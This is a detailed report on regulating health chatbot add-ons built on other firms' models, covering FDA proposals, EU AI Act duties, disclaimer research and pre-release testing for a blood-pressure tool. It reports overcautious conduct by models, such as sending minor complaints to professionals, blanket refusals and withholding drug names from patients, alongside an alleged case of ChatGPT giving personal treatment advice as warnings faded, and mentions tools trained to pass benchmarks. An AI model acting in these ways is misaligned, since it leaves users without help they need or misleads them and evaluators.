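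A platform's rules also protect the public only if the platform enforces them. When OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024, it said it would combine human and automated review with reports from users. Eight months later, Chu and colleagues still found many professional titles there, which suggests that a title such as "doctor" did not by itself lead to removal. A builder should not treat the platform's acceptance of its add-on as evidence that the add-on is safe or legal.

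### How the FDA would treat a device built on someone else's model

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper keeps responsibility with the device's sponsor, the company that asks for permission to sell it. The agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not "the foundation model standing alone", according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared.

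A builder therefore could not rely on the base model's high score on a medical exam, because the builder's own instructions and leaflets might make the answers better or worse. The emergency example above shows how a sensible restriction could do harm. Under the same principle, the base-model developer does not become the sponsor of every device that someone builds on its model.

The sponsor is responsible for parts of the device that it cannot inspect. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the base model can affect when a device refuses to answer and which version is running, while the sponsor may know little about how the developer trained, tested or updated that model.

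The FDA's proposed remedy is the foundation model master file. It would use a filing programme that the FDA already runs for device information, and would work as follows:

1. The base-model developer or the platform voluntarily sends the FDA a confidential file about the model.
2. It authorises a particular sponsor to refer to the file.
3. The sponsor cites the file in its own application.
4. FDA reviewers read the file alongside the application, without having to show it to the sponsor or the public.

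In an interview with MedTech Dive, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster compared this to an arrangement for drugs. A gel capsule maker may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug companies that buy its capsules, but the FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug in that capsule.

According to Hall Render, a developer's file on its model could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures and its safety guardrails. It could also include results on health benchmarks and for different patient groups, promises about updates, and whether audit logs are available. If twenty companies build on one model, its developer could use the file to explain the model to the FDA once.

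The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each sponsor would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. A builder that advertised its add-on as running on an "FDA-filed" model would mislead the public.

The arrangement would also help the FDA more than the builder. Builders need to know how the model tends to fail so they can design instructions and tests around those failures, but they cannot learn this from a confidential file held by the FDA. Hall Render advises companies to check their contracts for rights to audit the model, notice of updates, help with incidents and a plan in case the model becomes unavailable.

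It is also unclear whether developers would submit one. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that they have "limited incentive to disclose", but suggests that disclosure could help a developer attract device makers as customers. This is plausible for a company that wants to sell to the medical industry, but less so for one whose terms forbid regulated medical uses.

The FDA also asks who should monitor these devices after launch. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency mentions several groups besides manufacturers, including clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. Most of these groups have no role when a person at home asks a chatbot about a reading. The FDA has left open whether the approaches in its paper would need new legislation.

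### What the October 2026 comments say about accountability

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Much of the disagreement about accountability is between those who make the tools and those who use them in hospitals and clinics.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, mainly because they believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Hospital Association has sent the FDA recommendations on regulating these devices (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*). The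 American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports responsible innovation.

The AMA gave a further reason in an earlier letter about the White House's AI action plan, saying that doctors hesitate to use AI systems because they worry about being blamed for the systems' mistakes. It therefore wants to limit doctors' liability for such errors. In letters to Congress about mental health chatbots, the AMA argued that existing oversight suits products that stay the same, whereas a chatbot can move from casual conversation to something like therapy within one session. Medical Economics reports that the AMA wants developers to monitor these tools after release and to report serious incidents.

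The doctors and hospitals have a good but limited argument, although they have an obvious interest in someone else carrying the responsibility. A hospital sees how a tool performs on its own patients, but it can't retrain the model or compare results across all of the vendor's customers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well but that "that's not always happening". She also thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

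The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents device makers, base-model developers and health systems, so its members are on several sides of this dispute. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a tool acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise companies could describe similar devices differently and FDA reviewers would have no common standard. It also warns that abrupt boundaries between risk levels would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of the actual risk.

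The Chamber also objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It wants the FDA to consider what happens between the answer and the medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the answer. It distinguishes between a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment and one that recommends changing medication immediately.

That distinction is reasonable, but it helps the makers of consumer chatbots less than it might seem to. A company can count a doctor's review as a safeguard only if the review takes place, and a chatbot that tells users to discuss an answer with their doctor can't make them do so before acting on it.

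Device companies have mostly resisted new duties. An earlier round of comments on monitoring AI devices in use drew more than 100 responses. MedTech Dive reported that medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for reporting, while device companies asked the FDA to use its existing rules. The trade association AdvaMed was among the industry groups that pointed to the quality management rules device makers already have to follow, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. In a letter on generative AI, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) likewise asked the FDA to build on existing frameworks, though it also wanted guidance on monitoring after launch.

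Existing quality rules cover much of this safety work for a company that accepts that its product is a medical device. They cover less of it for a builder that says its tool is not a device, or for a base-model developer that does not sell one.

Individual companies' views vary more. The chief executive of UpDoc, whose diabetes software the FDA has cleared, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or hurried reactions to bad actors. The head of Aidoc, which develops AI for radiology, considered specific guidance helpful but not critical. Innolitics wants the FDA to accept less evidence before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, partly because the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it has revenue. Innolitics sells its services to those companies, and the risk of launching with less evidence would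 fall on the first patients to use a product.

The argument between doctors and "developers" does not settle who is responsible for a consumer add-on, because no doctor or hospital takes part and "developer" could mean either the builder or the company that trained the base model. The provider groups' reasoning suggests dividing responsibility between the two, since the builder is best equipped to evaluate the finished add-on and the base-model developer to evaluate the model. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. His approach would put duties on the base-model developer and the platform even if no builder were involved.

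At the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI devices, in November 2024, panel members debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, according to RAPS.

### What EU law requires base-model developers to tell builders

In the EU, builders have a legal right to some of the information that American builders must negotiate for. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.

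Annex XII to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the developer's acceptable use policy, the relevant software versions, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The developer must also keep more detailed technical documents, which the Commission's AI Office can demand.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they normally answer a builder's request for further information within 14 days.

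The FDA's list for a master file is more useful to a medical builder than Annex XII, which does not specifically cover failures in health care or results for different groups of patients. But the master file would be voluntary, and the builder might never see it. A builder selling in both the EU and the US should ask the developer for everything on both lists and keep the reply, even if it is a refusal.

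Article 25 determines when a company that changes someone else's AI system takes on the legal duties of its provider, the Act's term for the company chiefly responsible for a system. This happens in three situations:

- The company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

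The third situation fits a medical add-on best. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, but a builder that turns it into a class IIa medical device creates a high-risk system and becomes its provider. A few lines of instructions can be enough, because the test under the Act is whether the purpose changed, however little work that took.

The builder does not also become the provider of the base model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider only if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding written instructions and a few leaflets involves no retraining.

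The company that supplied the original system must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban on medical uses in a platform's terms might qualify as such a statement, which would leave the builder with full responsibility and less help. This exception does not remove the separate duty to supply documents under Article 53.

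Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs. A small builder may find it hard to get such an agreement, because the largest platforms mostly offer standard terms that the builder can only accept or decline.

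### Dividing the duties for Version B

The table below assumes that the small company offers Version B in the United States and the EU on another firm's platform. No single law sets out this division of duties, so the table combines the legal duties above with what each company can do in practice. Several rows depend on an agreement that the small company would have to negotiate. The last column matters because a contract shows only that someone promised to do the work.

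| Duty | Who performs it | Who checks it | Written evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the add-on is for and whether it is a device | Builder | A regulatory lawyer, and in the EU a notified body | A dated memo applying each legal test to the actual claims and functions |
| Confirm that the platform and the base-model developer allow this use | Builder | The platform and the developer | A saved copy of the terms and written permission for Version B |
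| Describe the model's limits and known failures | Base-model developer | Builder, which follows up on gaps | The Article 53 documents, the model's version number and replies to questions |
| Choose the leaflets and the blood-pressure targets | Builder | A doctor or pharmacist who did not choose them | A list of sources with dates and a signed review |
| Write instructions, including what to do in an emergency | Builder | A clinician who tries to make them fail | Every past version, with the reason for each change |
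| Check the name, the description and the sample questions | Builder | A lawyer, then the platform's reviewers | The approved wording and screenshots of what users see |
| Test the finished add-on | Builder | Clinicians independent of the builder and the base-model developer | The test plan, written beforehand, and all the results |
| Give notice of changes to the model | Base-model developer and platform | Builder, which repeats its tests | The notices, with dates, and the new results |
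| Pass on reports of dangerous answers | Platform | A named clinician at the builder | A log of when each report arrived and what the builder did |
| Switch the add-on off | Builder or platform | Both, in a rehearsal before launch | Emergency contacts and a record of how long the rehearsal took |

The builder can complete the rows on sources, instructions and wording without much help. The rows on permission for the use, notice of changes and reports of dangerous answers are the hardest, because they depend on larger companies that may offer only standard terms.

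If the company cannot get those three commitments, it could build a separate app and call the base model through an API. It would store the conversations itself and could add a second check on each answer. It might also be able to choose a fixed version of the model for a period. It would still need the developer's permission for medical use, and it would take on the platform's duties, including security and complaints. A company too small for that work would do better to offer Version A.

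## Setting limits on answers and writing disclaimers

The company behind the blood-pressure add-on has to decide which questions the tool will answer and what to tell people about its limits. Most companies start with a disclaimer saying that the tool is not a doctor or is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. They use it to show regulators that the tool is not a medical device, to warn users, and to limit their liability. Wording that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others well.

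### What a disclaimer can achieve

A disclaimer helps to show that a tool is not a medical device when the rest of the product matches it. Version A could carry a notice that it explains medicines and does not assess readings. The notice would be accurate if Version A also declined to assess readings. The same notice would do little to help Version B, because intended use also depends on design and marketing, and Version B is designed to assess readings.

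A disclaimer works as a warning if people see it before they act and learn what to do differently. Users can follow "do not change your dose until a pharmacist has checked this", but they cannot tell from "AI can make mistakes" which part of an answer might be wrong. Even a specific warning fails if the answer above contradicts it, for example by calling a symptom harmless.

Disclaimers that limit liability usually appear in contracts, and they are most useful between companies. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* for business customers states that the company "is not responsible or liable for any advice" a patient may receive. That wording can help decide whether OpenAI or its customer pays for a mistake, but it may not bind the patient, who never signed the contract.

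Terms that consumers accept on screen give a company only limited protection against injury claims. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot use them to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. California's Supreme Court refused in 1963 to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required of a patient. The terms may still help a company argue that the user ignored clear instructions, but that argument is harder to make if the company encouraged the use its terms prohibit.

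### What companies tell users and what they invite them to do

Under OpenAI's terms of service, its products are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", according to *ChatGPT Health lets you connect medical records to an AI*, a news article on the January 2026 launch. On its launch page, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and invited people to connect their medical records, upload files and ask questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?" A picture of the opening screen showed a prompt asking how the user was feeling and an option to get help understanding lab results.

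These statements do not strictly contradict each other. Someone could ask about a cholesterol trend to prepare for an appointment, as OpenAI describes, but a person with no appointment will probably treat the same answer as an assessment. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reports that the launch marketing also showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. Such requests are hard to distinguish from requests for treatment.

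Claude users who connect their medical records could also mistake an explanation of those records for a medical assessment, even if the answers include disclaimers. A company that advertises an "AI doctor", as Doctronic did, would find a "not a doctor" notice harder to defend.

The terms that apply to a product may be spread across several documents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override the company's other agreements where they conflict. A builder therefore needs to read all of them and should not assume that its users have read any of these documents.

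OpenAI relied on its terms when Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued it over ChatGPT's medical advice. The company responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. The article pointed out that OpenAI also invites people to upload their health records. Winters used the general chatbot before ChatGPT Health existed, so the later invitation is weak evidence of what OpenAI encouraged him to do. It would matter more in a claim by someone who had connected their records.

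### How often models give disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 100 in each of five areas, and asked each model every question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

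By this measure, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, the subject of the blood-pressure add-on.

Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 medical images and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and the four models from 2025 average about 10%.

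It is unclear why disclaimers became less common. In O'Donnell's article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggested that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about bad advice and use the products more. That is a plausible motive, but Sharma and colleagues could not see what the companies had changed.

Two studies from 2026 show that models still very often tell people to see a professional, even though they seldom describe their own limits:

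| Study | What the researchers asked | "Not a doctor" or similar | Advice to see a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 500 common medical questions, to models from 2025 | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues | 227 real patients' questions, to four models available in July 2025 | Not counted separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Questions from patients and caregivers about 19 mental health cases, to 41 models | 14% | 95% |

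*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily et al., 2026) found that 21 of the 41 models tested gave a "not a doctor" disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to paying users of its health feature in July, gave patients no such disclaimers but always advised them to see a professional. The researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions a product's builder would add, so the consumer products may behave differently. They also used a language model to do the counting. In a sample that people checked, it found advice to see a professional in 85% of answers, while the human coders found it in 74%.

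People whom a chatbot tells to see a doctor every time may not recognise when they need to go. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found that all four models they tested gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. However, three of the models also told most people with minor complaints to see a professional, although the researchers had judged that online advice would be enough at first.

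Disclaimers are also a poor sign of which answers are dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a study of fictional eye emergencies, found almost no link between how often DeepSeek R1 gave disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

How often a model includes a disclaimer depends on the type of question and the instructions, so a builder cannot assume that its tool will match published rates. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, found that models included disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but 28% of answers to questions with images. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which tested questions about the childhood illness Kawasaki disease, GPT-4o gave cautions in about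 70% of answers under one style of prompt and 1.3% under another.

### Whether users follow disclaimers

The clearest evidence that a warning can work comes from an experiment on medication questions. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people read questions aloud to simulated voice assistants, which gave advice that would have been harmful to follow. Sometimes the assistant also told them not to act on the advice without talking to a physician. People who heard this warning were significantly more likely to say they would contact a health professional before acting on the advice.

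The warning came immediately after the advice and included an instruction. The experiment also showed that a chatbot can undermine its own warning by first repeating the user's question correctly, as people were then more likely to say they would follow the harmful advice. A health chatbot does much the same when it mentions a user's medicines and readings before answering.

Larger and newer studies are less encouraging about general notices. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either a short notice that AI can make mistakes or a series of cards explaining particular risks with examples. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks. But people who saw the cards felt no more confident about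 deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

This experiment does not show whether the short notice has any effect, because every group saw either the notice or something stronger. Lower trust also does not necessarily mean better judgment, since a person who distrusts every answer may ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital. The cards also required more attention than users of most products are likely to give. Each one stayed on screen for five seconds before participants could rate its importance, and they then wrote down their thoughts.

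Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people 15 short chatbot answers about common symptoms (*But it sounded confident*, 2026). Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Depending on the example, 11% to 36% of participants believed inaccurate advice was accurate. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, without a clinician. The study cannot isolate the effect of the disclaimers because the answers also differed in other ways.

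Making a notice more prominent may not help much either. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant difference between small, bold and top-of-page disclaimers in a survey of 52 people. Some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. The sample was small and highly educated, so these findings are tentative. A larger experiment, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, also found that a disclaimer did not significantly change trust in AI-generated information.

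All the health studies measured what people said they believed or would do, and none followed patients to see whether they called a doctor. The evidence is stronger for placing a specific instruction next to risky advice than for using a general notice, but it does not justify relying on either to make dangerous advice safe.

### Why a warning can fade over a long conversation

A fixed notice below the chat stays visible, but people may stop noticing it. Bickmore and colleagues advise designers to use spoken warnings sparingly, because people find frequent ones annoying and ignore them.

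Warnings within the answers can become less frequent as a conversation gets longer. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after many messages of direct, personal advice, it may continue in the same style. The builder's instructions also make up a smaller share of the text. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software may shorten or drop earlier parts. Memory features can carry a familiar tone from one chat into the next.

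The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT's disclaimers to Winters faded in this way, becoming rarer as his conversations grew longer and eventually "disappearing" as he came to rely on the tool. In October 2024, he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test result in February 2025, according to the complaint, ChatGPT interpreted it without that advice and offered to help develop a treatment plan. He had a near-fatal pulmonary embolism in July 2025.

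No court has tested this allegation. Winters's lawyers chose the exchanges and drew the graph showing the decline. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned a neurologist and a "skilled provider" in June 2025, so its references to professionals had not stopped. Winters's questions had become more personal by then, which may have changed the answers as much as the length of the conversations did. Most of what his lawyers call disclaimers is advice to see a professional, which Sharma and colleagues would not have counted.

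Winters's failure-to-warn claim raises the question of whether OpenAI warned him adequately. The studies of disclaimer rates cannot settle this because they looked at replies to single questions. OpenAI has responded that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*.

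EMARKETER recommends keeping disclaimers visible throughout health conversations, but users may still stop noticing them. A builder could instead link a warning to particular risks, so that it appears whenever a user mentions a dangerous symptom or changing a dose, even late in a long conversation. In a separate app, ordinary software can add the warning, but on a chatbot platform the builder may only be able to give the chatbot written instructions to include it.

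### Limits that do more than a disclaimer

The most direct limit is to have the chatbot refuse requests to change a dose. This prevents some dangerous answers if the model follows the rule, but it can leave a person without help. Reis and colleagues cite a survey showing that people without regular primary care are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Telling someone without a doctor to ask one is of little use, and that person may guess or turn to a worse source.

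OpenAI makes a similar argument about access. Asked about the Winters case, its head of health products told a reporter that not everyone has timely, good-quality care and that AI can make online information clearer, according to Fierce Healthcare. She has a commercial interest in that view, but poor access to care is a real problem. It is a reason to provide useful information safely, but it does not justify letting a chatbot choose doses.

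Caution can also keep useful information from patients, such as the name of a drug they could ask a doctor about. Flathers and colleagues described a person with binge-eating disorder to AI models and asked for recommendations. The models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for the condition, in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When they mentioned it to patients or caregivers, they gave a dose in only 4 of 265 cases, so a tool can discuss a treatment without telling someone how much to take.

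A narrow refusal leaves users with more help than a broad one. The blood-pressure add-on can decline to choose a new dose while still explaining the leaflet's instructions, listing the symptoms that need urgent care and suggesting a pharmacist or a free nurse line.

Before answering, the add-on could also ask about danger signs such as chest pain, trouble breathing, fainting, weakness on one side of the body or difficulty speaking. The answers may reveal an emergency that the user did not think to mention. But every question takes time, and some people will give up before they reach the advice. The add-on would also collect more health data, and using that data to shape a reply can make it a medical device in the EU. One short question that covers all the signs is usually better than a long questionnaire. If the user has already described a danger sign, the add-on should skip the question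 and tell them to call emergency services.

Sending urgent cases to emergency care can save lives, but false alarms cost patients money and fill hospitals. OpenAI told reporters in July that its latest models recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed and didn't recommend it 99% of the time when it was unnecessary. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and independent tests have found higher error rates. Even a 1% error rate would cause many false alarms if emergencies are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is a real emergency, a tool that wrongly recommends emergency care in 1% of the others would cause about ten false alarms for every real case.

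A handover to a clinician suits decisions that are too risky for the tool but not urgent enough for an ambulance. A nurse, pharmacist or doctor receives the conversation and replies, whereas a tool that only says "see your doctor" leaves the user to find a clinician and explain the problem again. The company has to pay the clinicians, cover nights and weekends, protect the records it passes on and, in the United States, check that each clinician is licensed in the patient's state. It also has to tell users how long they will wait, because someone who expects an answer within minutes may delay seeking care elsewhere. A small company may be able to afford this only by charging users, which again excludes some of the people with the fewest alternatives.

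### A missed dose in the three versions of the add-on

Suppose a user who takes one 5-milligram amlodipine tablet each morning forgot yesterday's. Today the user's blood pressure is 158 over 96, and the user asks whether to take two tablets to catch up. According to the leaflet in the add-on's files, people should skip a tablet they missed by more than 12 hours and take the next one at the usual time.

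| | Poor reply | Better reply | Why it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: explains a medicine | "Many people take 10 milligrams, so two tablets should be fine. I am not a doctor." | "The leaflet advises against doubling up. Take today's tablet at the usual time. I can't assess your reading, but a pharmacist can." | It answers from the leaflet. The poor reply approves a higher dose for someone whose history it doesn't know, and the disclaimer does not undo that. |
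| Version B: interprets the user's readings | "That reading isn't dangerous, so don't worry. Consult your doctor." | "Your reading is above the usual target. The missed tablet may be one reason, but one reading can't show that. Don't double up. Rest, measure again, and call your pharmacist or doctor if it stays high." | It explains the reading without false reassurance and tells the user when to get help. |
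| Version C: tells the user to change the dose | "Take 10 milligrams today, then go back to 5." | After asking about danger signs: "Stay on your prescribed 5 milligrams. I've sent your readings to the clinic's nurse, who will reply today." | A missed tablet is not evidence that the prescribed dose is too low. A clinician decides on any change. |

Version C's better reply is honest only if the company has arranged for a nurse to receive the readings. All three versions should also tell the user to call emergency services if any danger signs appear. A clinician should check the wording against the current leaflet for each medicine, because the rule for a missed tablet differs between drugs.

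A blanket refusal would also be a poor reply. If Version A replied only that it could not discuss doses, the user would still not know whether to take the two tablets. The answer is already in the leaflet, and the add-on can repeat it without assessing anyone.

If the user has already taken two tablets, all three versions should instead tell them to take no more that day and to call a poison centre, pharmacist or doctor straight away, or emergency services if they have fainted or have trouble breathing. Amlodipine reaches its highest level in the blood 6 to 12 hours after a dose, so a user who feels well after an hour should still call. In the United States, poison centres answer calls free of charge at any hour, so they are a practical referral for someone who has no doctor.

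## Testing the tool before release

Even if a company gives its add-on good instructions and specific warnings, it has to test the finished tool to find out how often the tool gives dangerous answers. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer could cause and how many people will use the tool.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper has no legal force, but it describes in some detail how the agency might judge risk and what tests it might want. Its ideas formally apply only to device functions, though a builder whose tool is not a device can still use them to plan tests.

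### The FDA's risk grid

The discussion paper places each function of a tool on a grid. The horizontal axis shows what the function does, at four levels:

1. It gives non-directive information, such as a score for future cardiovascular risk.
2. It gives action-directing information, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action autonomously.

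The vertical axis shows how serious the consequences could be, from limited to severe, if someone relies on a wrong output. Risk rises towards the top right corner.

Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin both rank high, even though the software only gives advice. An autonomous tool that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

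No sharp line separates the first two levels. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". For example, many users would treat "people with your readings usually take 10 milligrams" as an instruction. Hall Render notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because a chat that begins with general facts can end in advice.

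The FDA may rank tools for patients as riskier than the same tools for professionals because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The three versions of the blood-pressure add-on might fall on the grid as follows:

| | What it does | Consequences of a wrong answer | Closest FDA example |
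|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: explains a medicine | Non-directive information | Usually limited, but serious if it leaves out a dangerous interaction | None |
| Version B: interprets the user's readings | Between non-directive and action-directing | Serious if it reassures someone who needs urgent care | The cardiovascular risk score, but with more personal advice |
| Version C: tells the user to change the dose | Action-directing | Serious, and severe for some patients | Adjusting insulin |

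Version C doesn't reach the third level because the user still decides whether to take the extra tablet. It would reach the fourth if it sent a new prescription to a pharmacy by itself.

Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, an international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She treats independence as a rough guide to the probability of harm, since fewer people can catch a mistake when the software acts alone. But an advisory tool that is often wrong could do more harm than an autonomous one that is almost always right. The grid doesn't include the error rate, so the company has to measure it.

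Covington also points out that the FDA hasn't explained how much evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid corresponds to its existing device classes. A company can work out roughly where Version C belongs on the grid but still not know how many patients it would have to study.

### The competency approach

Companies traditionally test medical software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs. A chatbot accepts any question, and *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA acknowledging that the range may be too large for this to be practical. The agency's alternative borrows from medical schools, which test a set of core skills and then watch the student at work, because an examiner can't ask about every patient the student will meet.

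The first stage of testing a chatbot is benchmarking, which means running the finished tool through many prepared cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten skills that the FDA might want tested. The examples on the right show how each skill could apply to the blood-pressure add-on.

| Skill | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | The user mentions blurred vision in the sixth message, after a reading of 190 over 125. |
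| Staying within its purpose | The user begs for a new dose. Refusing an ordinary question about the leaflet also counts as a failure. |
| Admitting uncertainty | The user asks about a blood-pressure target on which guidelines disagree. |
| Clinical knowledge | The user also takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug whose dose amlodipine limits. |
| Gathering information | The user reports high readings but doesn't say that they missed several tablets. |
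| Handling numbers | The user types 94 over 152, with the two figures reversed. |
| Communication | Someone who reads with difficulty has to understand how soon to call a doctor. |
| Consistency | The user asks the same question five times in different words. |
| Performance across groups | The user writes in a dialect or a second language. |
| Acting safely, for tools that take actions | The add-on orders a refill, and the pharmacy's system returns an error. |

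The company would have to set the cases, scoring rules and pass marks before testing starts. The scorers should be independent of both the company and the base-model developer. A language model could score the answers if it is equally independent, but clinicians should also score a sample because automated scoring can give answers too much credit, as it did in the study of 41 models by Flathers and colleagues.

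Public benchmarks are cheap but have known weaknesses. The questions may have been in the base model's training data, may be so easy that weak tools also score well, or may not resemble what users ask. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain test sets and run part of the assessment. That would help small builders that can't afford their own panels of doctors, and it would let regulators compare tools on the same questions. But companies might train their tools to pass the test unless the organisations kept the questions secret and replaced them regularly.

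The second stage is clinical confirmation, which checks whether the tool also works in realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, beginning with those that expose patients to the least risk:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the tool on real past cases. For the add-on, these could be messages that patients once sent to a clinic about their blood pressure.
2. In a shadow deployment, the tool answers live questions but nobody uses its answers. The add-on could run alongside a pharmacy's telephone line while the pharmacists advise callers as usual.
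3. With standardised patients, trained actors play set cases and talk to the tool.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the tool's answers to real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the tool.
5. In a prospective study, real patients use the tool and researchers follow what happens to them. Some of these studies are randomised trials.

The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. The right method would depend on the tool's purpose and risk.

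The first two methods and the fourth assess what a consumer tool writes, but they don't show what an ordinary person does after reading it. Trained actors don't fully solve this problem, because an actor knows which symptoms belong to the case and can describe them clearly, while a worried person at home may leave out the important one.

### The missing pass mark

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already have to do. Verification checks that a product meets its written specification. Validation checks that it meets the needs of the people who will use it. She doubts whether the new terms will make anything clearer.

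Lenz's more important criticism is that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain how to write design requirements for software whose answers vary, which she thinks the agency should have dealt with first. Device makers normally derive the pass marks for their tests from design requirements, which state in advance what the product must do.

The list of ten skills adds to the older terms because it tells a builder what to look for. But Lenz is right about the pass marks. A company could follow every step in the discussion paper, find that Version B misses 2% of emergencies, and still not know whether the version is good enough to release.

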